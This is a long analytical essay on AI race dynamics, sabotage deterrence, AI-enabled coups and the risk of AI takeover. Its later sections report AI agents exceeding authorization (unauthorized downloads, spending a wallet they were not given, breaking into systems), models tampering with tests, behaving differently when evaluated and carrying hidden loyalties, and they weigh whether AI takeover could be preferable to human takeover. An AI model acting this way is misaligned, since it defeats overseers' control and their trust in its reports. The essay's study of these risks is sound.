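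Theft may also get harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to decline sharply once AI has replaced human researchers, because no humans will know the important secrets anymore. The commenter also thinks a company further into the explosion than its rivals would be much harder for them to hack. Both points are plausible, but they depend on the AI systems themselves keeping the secrets, so a developer that can't fully trust its AI can't be sure of its lead.

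Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far behind a follower can fall. The best of them are Chinese, and the six- or seven-month gap that Mantell and Stewart reported in cybersecurity is close to Wildeford and Delaney's estimate that China was about six months behind in 2025. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, and public comparisons leave out whatever the laboratories haven't released. Still, there is no sign here that either side is pulling far ahead, and the lead in the table is about as long as the real one.

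American export rules are meant to widen that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium and want sellers to obtain a licence that names the chips and their buyer. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed in their approved locations, and a smuggled chip could detect that it had crossed a border and disable itself. The proposal is aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states, but the United States also restricts sales to China.

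Until recently, Chinese laboratories could get round the restrictions by using Nvidia chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely.

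If such rules turned a six-month lead into a year just before a software explosion, the leader would have time for 40 doublings at its new speed instead of 20. The rules could therefore matter far more than their present effect suggests. But they don't stop ideas or stolen files from crossing borders, and a country that sees itself falling further behind has more reason to act before it is too late.

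### Threatening to sabotage the leader

The United States seriously considered such action in the early 1960s, when it thought about crippling China's nuclear programme. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, want to use the threat of such action as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

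Suppose the United States races to build a superintelligence. China is in danger whether or not the United States keeps control of the system, so it has good reason to disable the project. If the Americans know this, they have good reason not to start.

China would begin with spying. It could then secretly corrupt the training so that the model turned out worse than expected, or openly attack a data centre's cooling and power systems over the internet. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and attacks on unrelated targets last. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be needed. They also doubt that the leader could protect itself, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. To keep sabotage from turning into war, governments would tell each other in advance what they would attack, build data centres far from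 cities and allow inspections.

This requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. Senior American officials said they were surprised, for example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Spies could also raise false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and recommend an attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a response.

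Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country crosses a usable red line when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They argue that the line needn't be exact, because the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks it would answer with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

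But laboratories are approaching this red line gradually. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and still found much of the evidence about AI's effect on the company's research ambiguous. A foreign intelligence service would presumably find that effect harder to judge.

Speed is another difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks automated research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before anybody could react. They reply that most projections give months to years. But the leader's advantage in the table grows from fourfold to two-thousandfold in three months, and a government could easily take that long to work out what its spies had found. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies much the same weakness in an older idea, a treaty whose members would bomb a rogue data centre if necessary. The treaty would work only if outsiders could spot dangerous progress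 and interrupt it in time.

Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, wonders what a few months of sabotage would achieve even if it worked. It would achieve quite a lot in a close race, since a six-month delay would wipe out a six-month lead. But the saboteur would then be level or ahead, and the other side would have the same reason to attack it. Countries years behind would gain little unless they could keep the sabotage up.

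The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat wouldn't be credible. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about North Korea, which gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting the bomb.

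Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, doubt that the threat would deter anyone even if it were believable. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well risk sabotage. They also fear that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoia in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

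Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself. A frightened government might attack whether or not anybody had written rules for it, and clear warnings at least make mistakes less likely. This is a fair defence of the warnings and inspections, but it is less convincing as evidence that sabotage would keep the peace, because the same fear would make both sides want to hide their work.

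Mazarr proposes almost the opposite in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. A later RAND report suggests that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead afterwards if they cope better with the disruption.

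The two approaches conflict over whether to protect the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them left vulnerable because everyone fears a leader that can't be stopped. Mazarr is willing to protect them because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If he is right, his plan is much safer. But if a six-month lead can become a millionfold advantage within half a year, protecting the data centres would also protect whoever was about to dominate everyone else.

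## How a small group could take and keep control

A country that outgrew all the others could still be a democracy. A few people who wanted to rule it would also have to overcome its internal checks, the most basic of which is that rulers need help. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

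### Why rulers have needed other people

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Tom Davidson of Forethought distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting leader gradually takes control of the courts and the legislature, as happened in Venezuela.

Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army can take over a country. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most join whichever side they expect to win. If they think a coup has already succeeded, they go along with it, even if most of them privately dislike it. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so military coups are very rare there.

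New rulers also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it handed power back to a more democratic one. An executive coup requires cooperation throughout, because the leader must offer supporters a cause they can believe in and find officials willing to carry out each step.

An automated army or civil service would have whatever loyalties its developers and owners gave it. It might refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do, or it might never refuse any order. Automation could also make a government less dependent on its citizens. Countries rich in natural resources often have less accountable governments because their money doesn't come from taxing citizens. Taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect.

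This would take far more capable AI than exists today, including robots that can replace soldiers. But the danger could become serious before a government had automated its whole army. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to stand aside whenever the law is unclear may therefore be less safe than it sounds.

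### Three risk factors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power.

| Risk factor | Who is best placed to use it | Main obstacle | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce openly loyal to one leader | Heads of state and military chiefs | Everyone can see it happening | AI that follows the law; command divided among many people |
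| AI with hidden loyalties | Leaders of AI companies | Somebody may discover it | Independent audits; several suppliers |
| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Company leaders, or officials who control a project | Rivals with similar systems | Access for staff, auditors and legislators |

A head of state has the simplest route to control because he can openly demand loyal AI. The American president is already commander-in-chief, and existing military AI follows instructions while its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If robots replaced those operators during a confrontation with China, the government might still have the AI follow instructions, leaving no one who could refuse an illegal order. Davidson thinks this could be enough for a coup even if the president had no better AI than anyone else.

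A company's leaders have no such authority over an army, so they would need AI that appeared to serve the government but was secretly loyal to them. If AI that obeys the chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers, it could build this secret loyalty into its successors long before any government buys them. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to discover.

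Hiding control of AI systems would probably remain difficult for some time. Davidson points out that somebody could invent a new test years later and apply it to a stored copy of the model. An army would also use hundreds of different AI systems in its equipment, and keeping hidden control of them all might be very hard. A company considering such a plan would face a real risk of getting caught until quite late in an intelligence explosion.

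Exclusive access comes more easily to companies because they already use their new models internally for months before releasing them. In the earlier example, a six-month lead was long enough for the leader to become a million times as efficient as its rival. Access may also narrow inside the company. Many employees now use the best models because they need them for research, but automating research would remove that need, and executives could restrict the models on security grounds while exempting themselves. Davidson is less sure that access alone would be enough for a coup. The most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on making other institutions' AI loyal.

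Many of the proposed safeguards depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A chief executive could weaken the company's audits, and a president could ignore a rule against partisan use of AI. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist such changes, and that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself. It also expects that many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance arose. The last reply seems the most convincing, because even an imperfect safeguard would force a leader to commit to a risky plan early, while others could still stop it.

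The safeguards would be hardest to apply to a single national AI project. Nobody outside it would know enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the army would have no other supplier of AI. Forethought therefore advises against such a project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. But Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed project could be safer than the current situation, because AI companies now face so few constraints. He would prefer several regulated projects to either.

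### Davidson's estimate

When asked, Davidson estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, with no time limit, but called the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. He is less confident that one of them would do something as extreme as creating a secretly loyal AI, or that it would work.

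Davidson gave these two uncertain steps roughly a 40% chance each, or 16% for both. If each were 20%, the result would be 4%, and if each were 60%, it would be 36%. He also wondered whether his total should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each route had a 16% chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 29%. The estimate is mainly useful for showing what he considers uncertain. It is weak evidence about the size of the risk, but the risk would be negligible only under very optimistic assumptions.

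### What could prevent a takeover

Dissent inside the company or government is the most familiar protection. As Davidson says, a company that told all its employees to keep quiet about a coup would soon be in the news. This protection is strong today but weakens as AI takes over more jobs. Forethought wants companies to give employees a say in AI development even after AI could replace them, but a company in a close race might think this would slow it down too much. Dissent is also most effective early, when officials can still refuse to buy a dangerous system, but the danger is then easy to dismiss as speculative.

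AI that follows the law could replace some of this dissent. A soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear, while an AI trained to refuse such orders might refuse every time. It would still need to know what the law requires. The US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but Davidson isn't confident that its text rules out a robot army that obeys the president. The law can also change during an executive coup. If a president fills the courts with loyalists who approve each new power, an AI that accepts their rulings will help the coup. Davidson suggests that the AI could instead predict how judges acting in good faith would rule. This is better, although somebody still has to decide what good faith means.

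Perfect obedience to the law also has a drawback. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States exists because part of the British state broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that society might not want to rule out every such break, and noted that the design of an automated army will determine whom it supports, whether or not anyone has thought carefully about the choice.

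Filan also argued that hidden loyalties should frighten the people who create them. If a company can train an AI to deceive everyone else, the AI may be deceiving the company too. An executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of handing the world to an AI. Davidson answered that the company could keep some tests secret from the AI, and that companies may be willing to deploy their systems widely despite similar doubts. Filan's argument might deter a cautious executive, but a reckless or overconfident one is more likely to attempt a coup in the first place.

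Rival companies could provide a more dependable check. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. Two companies that trained their systems separately could also examine each other's models. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems or persuade both companies to cooperate. This works only if neither company's AI is far more capable than the other's.

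Foreign governments have less influence over what happens inside a country. Davidson thinks autocracies such as China and Russia are at particular risk because their leaders have already removed many of the usual checks. American companies could refuse to sell them advanced AI, but he expects China to eventually develop its own and sell it to other autocracies. Outside powers might do more to limit a new dictator's actions abroad, but they might be too weak to do so if the coup happened in the country that led the world in AI.

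### Who directs frontier AI in 2026

Anthropic's public offering has made it unusually easy to study who controls one leading developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes two special shares that carry no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds one share and can use it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

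*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders effectively choose three. Ordinary shareholders therefore have very little say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one exception. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The founders lose their share of the votes after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company.

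At Anthropic, the trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors by four to three when every seat is filled. As of early October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Those were the rules before the flotation. The founders also helped choose the first trustees, which might protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

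It is also unclear how secure the trust's power is. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In June, before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Under either account, the trustees couldn't keep their power if everyone else opposed them, but the founders would need allies to remove them.

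The structure is meant to last. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' share is gone, making a hostile takeover harder. This protection also makes it harder for anyone else to correct the company's leaders. With four of the five trustee posts filled, eleven founders and trustees hold most of the formal power over one of the world's leading AI developers.

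This is strong evidence that control is concentrated, but it doesn't show that anyone intends to abuse it. Voting rights are also weak evidence of who can use the strongest model inside the company without supervision, which matters more for a coup. It is unclear even who has the authority to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who discussed the filing with Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit requirement that the board make that decision.

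OpenAI's structure is different but leaves some of the same uncertainty. Its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a release. But many people sit on both boards, and chief executive Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI has also shown how formal power can fail. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but the company reinstated him four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The employees had influence because the company could hardly continue without them, which supports the idea that leaders need cooperation. But they used that influence to restore a chief executive against the wishes of the board that was supposed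 to oversee him. The need for human cooperation limits leaders who lack it, but it can also strengthen a popular leader.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns the government's power over a company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026).

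In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Forethought had hoped that supply contracts would restrain governments because no government can change them alone. But in this case, the government could reject the terms and penalize the supplier. Still, the company refused a powerful customer and could challenge the penalty in court, which would be much harder under a dictatorship. The dispute shows that each side still has some power to check the other. It doesn't show how long a company could hold out if its competitors accepted the government's terms.

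The appeals court's majority also accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This resembles Forethought's concern about hidden loyalties. A government has a legitimate reason to worry about this, because a supplier that can block an abuse of its AI might also be able to interfere for its own purposes. Nothing in the dispute shows that the Pentagon planned a coup or that Anthropic had corrupted its models.

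### Why such a regime might not end

Past dictatorships have often weakened when the ruler died, the heirs quarrelled or the officials stopped believing in the cause. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans could remove these causes of change. They think such AI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of aims exactly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions or even trillions of years. Whether anyone would do this is a separate question.

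A written constitution can survive for centuries, but later generations interpret it in new ways. A digital mind that understood the founder's aims could interpret it instead. The regime could store many copies of this mind, use error correction to repair damaged ones, and run an unaltered copy whenever a new question arose. AI officials wouldn't age, and they could check one another against the original and reset any whose aims had changed. The founder's death would then matter much less. The founder also wouldn't need allies, because AI could replace them.

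The same methods could preserve a democratic constitution or a promise to protect minorities. Lock-in is most dangerous when the aims are bad or when the people who chose them left no way to correct a mistake. A ruler could also decide to allow later changes, though nobody else could force him to.

To last, the regime would have to keep its AI under control and defend itself against outsiders. A rival state with similar technology could defeat it, so Finnveden and colleagues' argument is strongest for an institution that already has overwhelming economic and military power. A smaller dictatorship might survive by making a deal with a superpower, as Davidson suggests. Natural disasters would be less of a threat if the regime kept copies of its AI in many places, but identical copies could share a flaw that nobody had noticed.

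The longest forecasts of a regime's survival depend on a very low risk of collapse. A regime with a constant 1% risk of collapse each year has an even chance of surviving 69 years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. AI might make a regime that secure, but it would have to remove every serious cause of failure at once, and nobody has built an institution remotely as reliable.

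A regime could do enormous harm without lasting a million years. If its risk of collapse were one in a thousand each year, it would have an even chance of surviving for about 700 years. The risk would probably be highest early on, while the regime still depended on some people and hadn't yet learned whether its AI would obey.

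## Loss of control to the AI, and whether it is worse than rule by a few

Nobody knows how to write aims directly into an AI, so a dictator's AI might disobey, just as any developer's might. Developers instead reward the behaviour they like and hope the right aims result. If a powerful enough system ends up with the wrong aims, people may be unable to stop it, even if no human ever tried to seize power.

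### How control could pass to the AI

When developers train a model on a task, they score its attempts and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program, and an automatic grader checks only whether the program passes ten tests. The model could fix the fault or tamper with the tests. Both earn full marks, so if the model tampers, training makes it more likely to do so again. Human graders miss things too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November that an AI can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*.

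Enough training of this kind may give a model lasting aims. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that these would include succeeding at the current task, repeating the kinds of actions that worked before, and becoming more capable in general. The last is the most worrying because computing power, money and access to other systems help with almost any task. An AI that aimed only to finish its work might resist a shutdown because it would leave the work unfinished.

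Developers could correct such aims if they noticed them, but tests become less informative as models improve. Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model could therefore pass every test because it recognizes them, even if its aims are bad.

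A fast takeoff would also leave less time to correct problems. Christiano told Patel that in a rapid intelligence explosion, developers would quite likely lose control at some point. They might see trouble coming and still have a strong reason not to slow down, because a rival could steal the system and carry on. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

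### How one flaw could reach every later system

An AI that trains a stronger successor could also pass on its faults. In an automated laboratory, the current system would write the practice tasks, grade the answers and inspect the finished successor. If its own training has taught it to tamper with tests, it may give full marks to a successor that tampers, even if it has no plan to deceive. An AI that did plan to deceive could deliberately train its successors to share its aims, much as a chief executive could use obedient AI to build secret loyalties into later models.

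Independent checks would make this much less likely. Suppose each check misses a certain flaw one time in five. If five generations each go through an independent check, the flaw gets past all five only about once in 3,000 times. But if every checker descends from the flawed system and has the same blind spot, a flaw that gets past the first check also gets past the rest, so it still survives one time in five.

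Good behaviour could spread in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will work out how to build safer ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. It is an encouraging early sign that the Claude agents found a better way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Christiano told Patel that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. AI would have to find the rest of the solution during the intelligence explosion, so people would have to rely on its safety research before they knew whether they could trust it.

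### What AI systems did in 2026

By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its AI systems did things nobody had authorized. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one agent that downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website and another that spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers hadn't given it. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether this was acceptable and then went ahead, so ignorance of the rules can't fully explain what they did.

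In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an attack on its systems. OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside companies. Field reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code and created a fake user to persuade the person in charge of the software that the code was reasonable.

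In most of these cases, the AI was trying to complete a task someone had given it. The cases are strong evidence that current training can produce behaviour developers don't want, but much weaker evidence that any model seeks power for its own sake. A few reports are more worrying. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an earlier case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe groups of OpenAI agents that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. All three believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they may favour the most alarming interpretation. But an AI would seek resources and access if training had given it a general aim of becoming more capable.

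The automated graders also failed. One marked some of the agent's answers in the hospital case as correct. In October, another tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, sees reason to believe that training had rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating before the Hugging Face attack. If so, flawed grading had already shaped the models' behavior.

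OpenAI took until August or September to discover three of the four June cases it disclosed in October. If an AI's efficiency doubled every nine days, as in the earlier takeoff example, it would become about a hundred times as efficient during a two-month delay. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and testing and expanded its monitoring. These changes should prevent some repeats, but a more capable system might be better at avoiding the monitors.

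### What Christiano and Hubinger expect

Christiano said in November that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers such a takeover "something like a coin flip", according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much. He also puts the chance of superintelligence within the year at one in three. If only a superintelligence could take over, his estimates imply that one arriving that soon, without such precautions, would be more than 30% likely to do so.

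He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. But according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he wrote when he joined the board in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on giving AI the aims its developers intend. In a September post, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considers current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). In the same post, which Axios reproduces in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

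The two estimates are hard to compare, because Christiano's covers any AI takeover and Hubinger's covers only human extinction, over different periods. Both are personal judgements, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that many serious researchers give much lower figures. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified loss of control as the cause, the typical answer rose to 10%, although a disaster from one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight. It is more informative that people responsible for safety at two leading developers consider the danger serious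 and the problem unsolved.

### Extinction, powerlessness and benign rule

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals make the important decisions on Earth, as humans do now. An American president would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary citizen would have of stopping the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep their environment habitable. AI systems could cause these deaths without hating people, if their goals led them to take the land and energy people depend on.

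People might also survive but have no power. They could be fairly comfortable, but only for as long as this suited the AI, or at least didn't get in its way. Wells quotes Christiano as saying that even this outcome would end human self-determination.

The AI might also rule well. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* suggested making an AI such as Claude a temporary guardian of humanity, with a fixed term after which people could replace it. Claude answered that it would be very reluctant to take power and would want extensive checks. Its answer is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. People would still have control if they could actually end the guardian's term. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on the AI's aims, and even kind aims could go wrong. Another commenter imagined a superintelligence deciding that people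 would be happiest locked up somewhere safe and drugged into permanent bliss.

### Davidson's comparison

Tom Davidson's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares a takeover by AI with a takeover by a person who uses AI. Davidson worries about both but leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad, partly because he expects even a power-seeking AI to have goals that are broadly good by human standards.

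Davidson first compares average values, and expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from bad behaviour that nobody sees. Developers, by contrast, mostly reward AI for being kind and honest, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than society can watch a person's. A commenter objected that any sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training, whatever its aims, so that it could pursue them later. If so, its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do once nobody could stop it.

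The average AI and the average person might never try to take over. Davidson accepts that a takeover would be evidence of bad values in either case, but he thinks it could count more heavily against an AI, because AI values are much more uncertain than people's. An AI might care about almost anything, while most people value things like friendship and pleasure.

He then qualifies this argument by saying that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts correction, and less on what it wants the future to be like. An AI that cared deeply about human welfare might take over because it thought it could do more good that way. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training in obedience had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI's other values were bad.

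The risk of cruelty makes human takeover look worse than AI takeover. People who seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy), and some want revenge or enjoy causing pain. An AI with strange aims would usually have no reason to torture anyone. Davidson concedes that a ruler with completely secure power would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people. The risk of cruelty is still his strongest argument, because a sadist with unlimited power could create a future worse than extinction.

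Davidson also thinks competence is a very big advantage of rule by an AI. A system able to seize power would have to be extremely capable, so it would probably avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling a threat from another powerful actor. But he notes that a person who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. Competence is also reassuring only if the ruler's aims are tolerable, since a capable ruler with terrible aims does more damage than an incompetent one.

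Changes in training could undermine Davidson's first premise. He expects future models to learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, with far less training in kindness. These tasks reward steady progress and efficient use of resources, and they discourage anything the job doesn't require. An AI with those drives might use much of the future for things worthless to people, though Davidson expects some concern for people to remain. He suggests training programming models in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how the models treat them. The 2026 cases make his worry more serious, because the agents raised ethical doubts but finished the job anyway.

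### The selection argument in numbers

A simple model shows how selection can reverse a comparison of averages. Put values on a scale where the average person is at 0 and higher is better. Suppose that AI values follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a spread (standard deviation) of 3, that human values have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and that only those with values below −1 seize power. With mean μ and spread σ, the average among those who seize power is:

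μ − σ φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (−1 − μ)/σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. For AI, z is −0.67 and the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.27, so the average is 1 − 3 × 1.27, or about −2.8.

| Who seizes power | Mean before selection | Spread | Share below −1 | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |
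| Human, narrow spread | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| Human, wide spread | 0 | 3 | 37% | −3.1 |

With the narrow human spread, AI starts one point better than people but ends up 1.3 points worse. With the wide spread, the human who seizes power is slightly worse than the AI. The two are equal at a human spread of about 2.7. Whether the AI is worse than the human therefore depends heavily on how far the worst people fall below the average, and nobody has measured that on any such scale.

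The model also leaves out Davidson's point that bad values are not the main factor in who seizes power. Suppose a separate trait, such as respect for rules, decides this instead, and its correlation with values is only 0.3. If the same shares as before seize power, the average falls to −0.1 for AI and −0.5 for people with the narrow spread, so AI comes out ahead. If the correlation is above about 0.44, AI falls behind again.

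The comparison also leaves out who would have the opportunity to take over. Heads of state, company leaders and perhaps thieves have the best chance, and their values may differ a lot from those of a random person. Averaging the outcomes also means counting extinction as just another low score that good outcomes can offset, even though people cannot recover from extinction as they can from many other bad outcomes.

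### The replies to Davidson

Hubinger replied that Davidson's view is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson asked whether the difficulty affects how bad an AI takeover would be, or only how likely. Hubinger thought it affects both. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and AI takes over in 5% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. Ten out of eleven takeovers then happen when alignment is hard, which is also when the AI's values are likely to be worst. Keeping the AI's mean at 1 in the model above would therefore be a mistake.

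Hubinger also expected developers to rely much more on training that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Another commenter doubted that this would change much, because developers could still shape an AI's values by choosing its training data. The events of 2026 favour Hubinger's view, though they involved models far too weak to take over the world.

Davidson doubts that AI would have completely alien aims, because he thinks people and AI naturally divide the world into similar concepts. A critic answered that neural networks often learn something other than what their trainers wanted, citing a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. Someone else pointed out that this shows an AI can learn the wrong aim, but not that the aim will be alien. The distinction may not be much comfort, since an AI that filled the world with rulers would be a disaster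 even though its aim was easy to understand.

The same critic argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than rule by a few people to cause extinction, since almost no competent human wants extinction, while many possible AI aims would lead to it. Another commenter questioned this because no human has ever had so much power. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler with AI might replace everyone. The critic replied that most human desires concern other people, even when the desire is to make them cower, and that a horrible regime at least leaves some chance of later improvement.

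Others also thought people could recover more easily from human rule than from AI rule. A human ruler can die, change his mind or come to care about others. One commenter objected that such a ruler would ask a superintelligence how to make his power permanent. The lock-in methods described earlier could remove most of the difference, but only if they worked and the ruler chose to use them. An AI would start without the human weaknesses that have ended many dictatorships.

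A commenter who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, drew the opposite conclusion from Davidson's arguments, that human takeover would be better on average, though with significant uncertainty. Another commenter added that people working on alignment should compare the cases where they narrowly succeed with those where they narrowly fail. An AI that narrowly escaped control would be more likely to keep some human values, so the gap might be smaller than a comparison of typical cases suggests.

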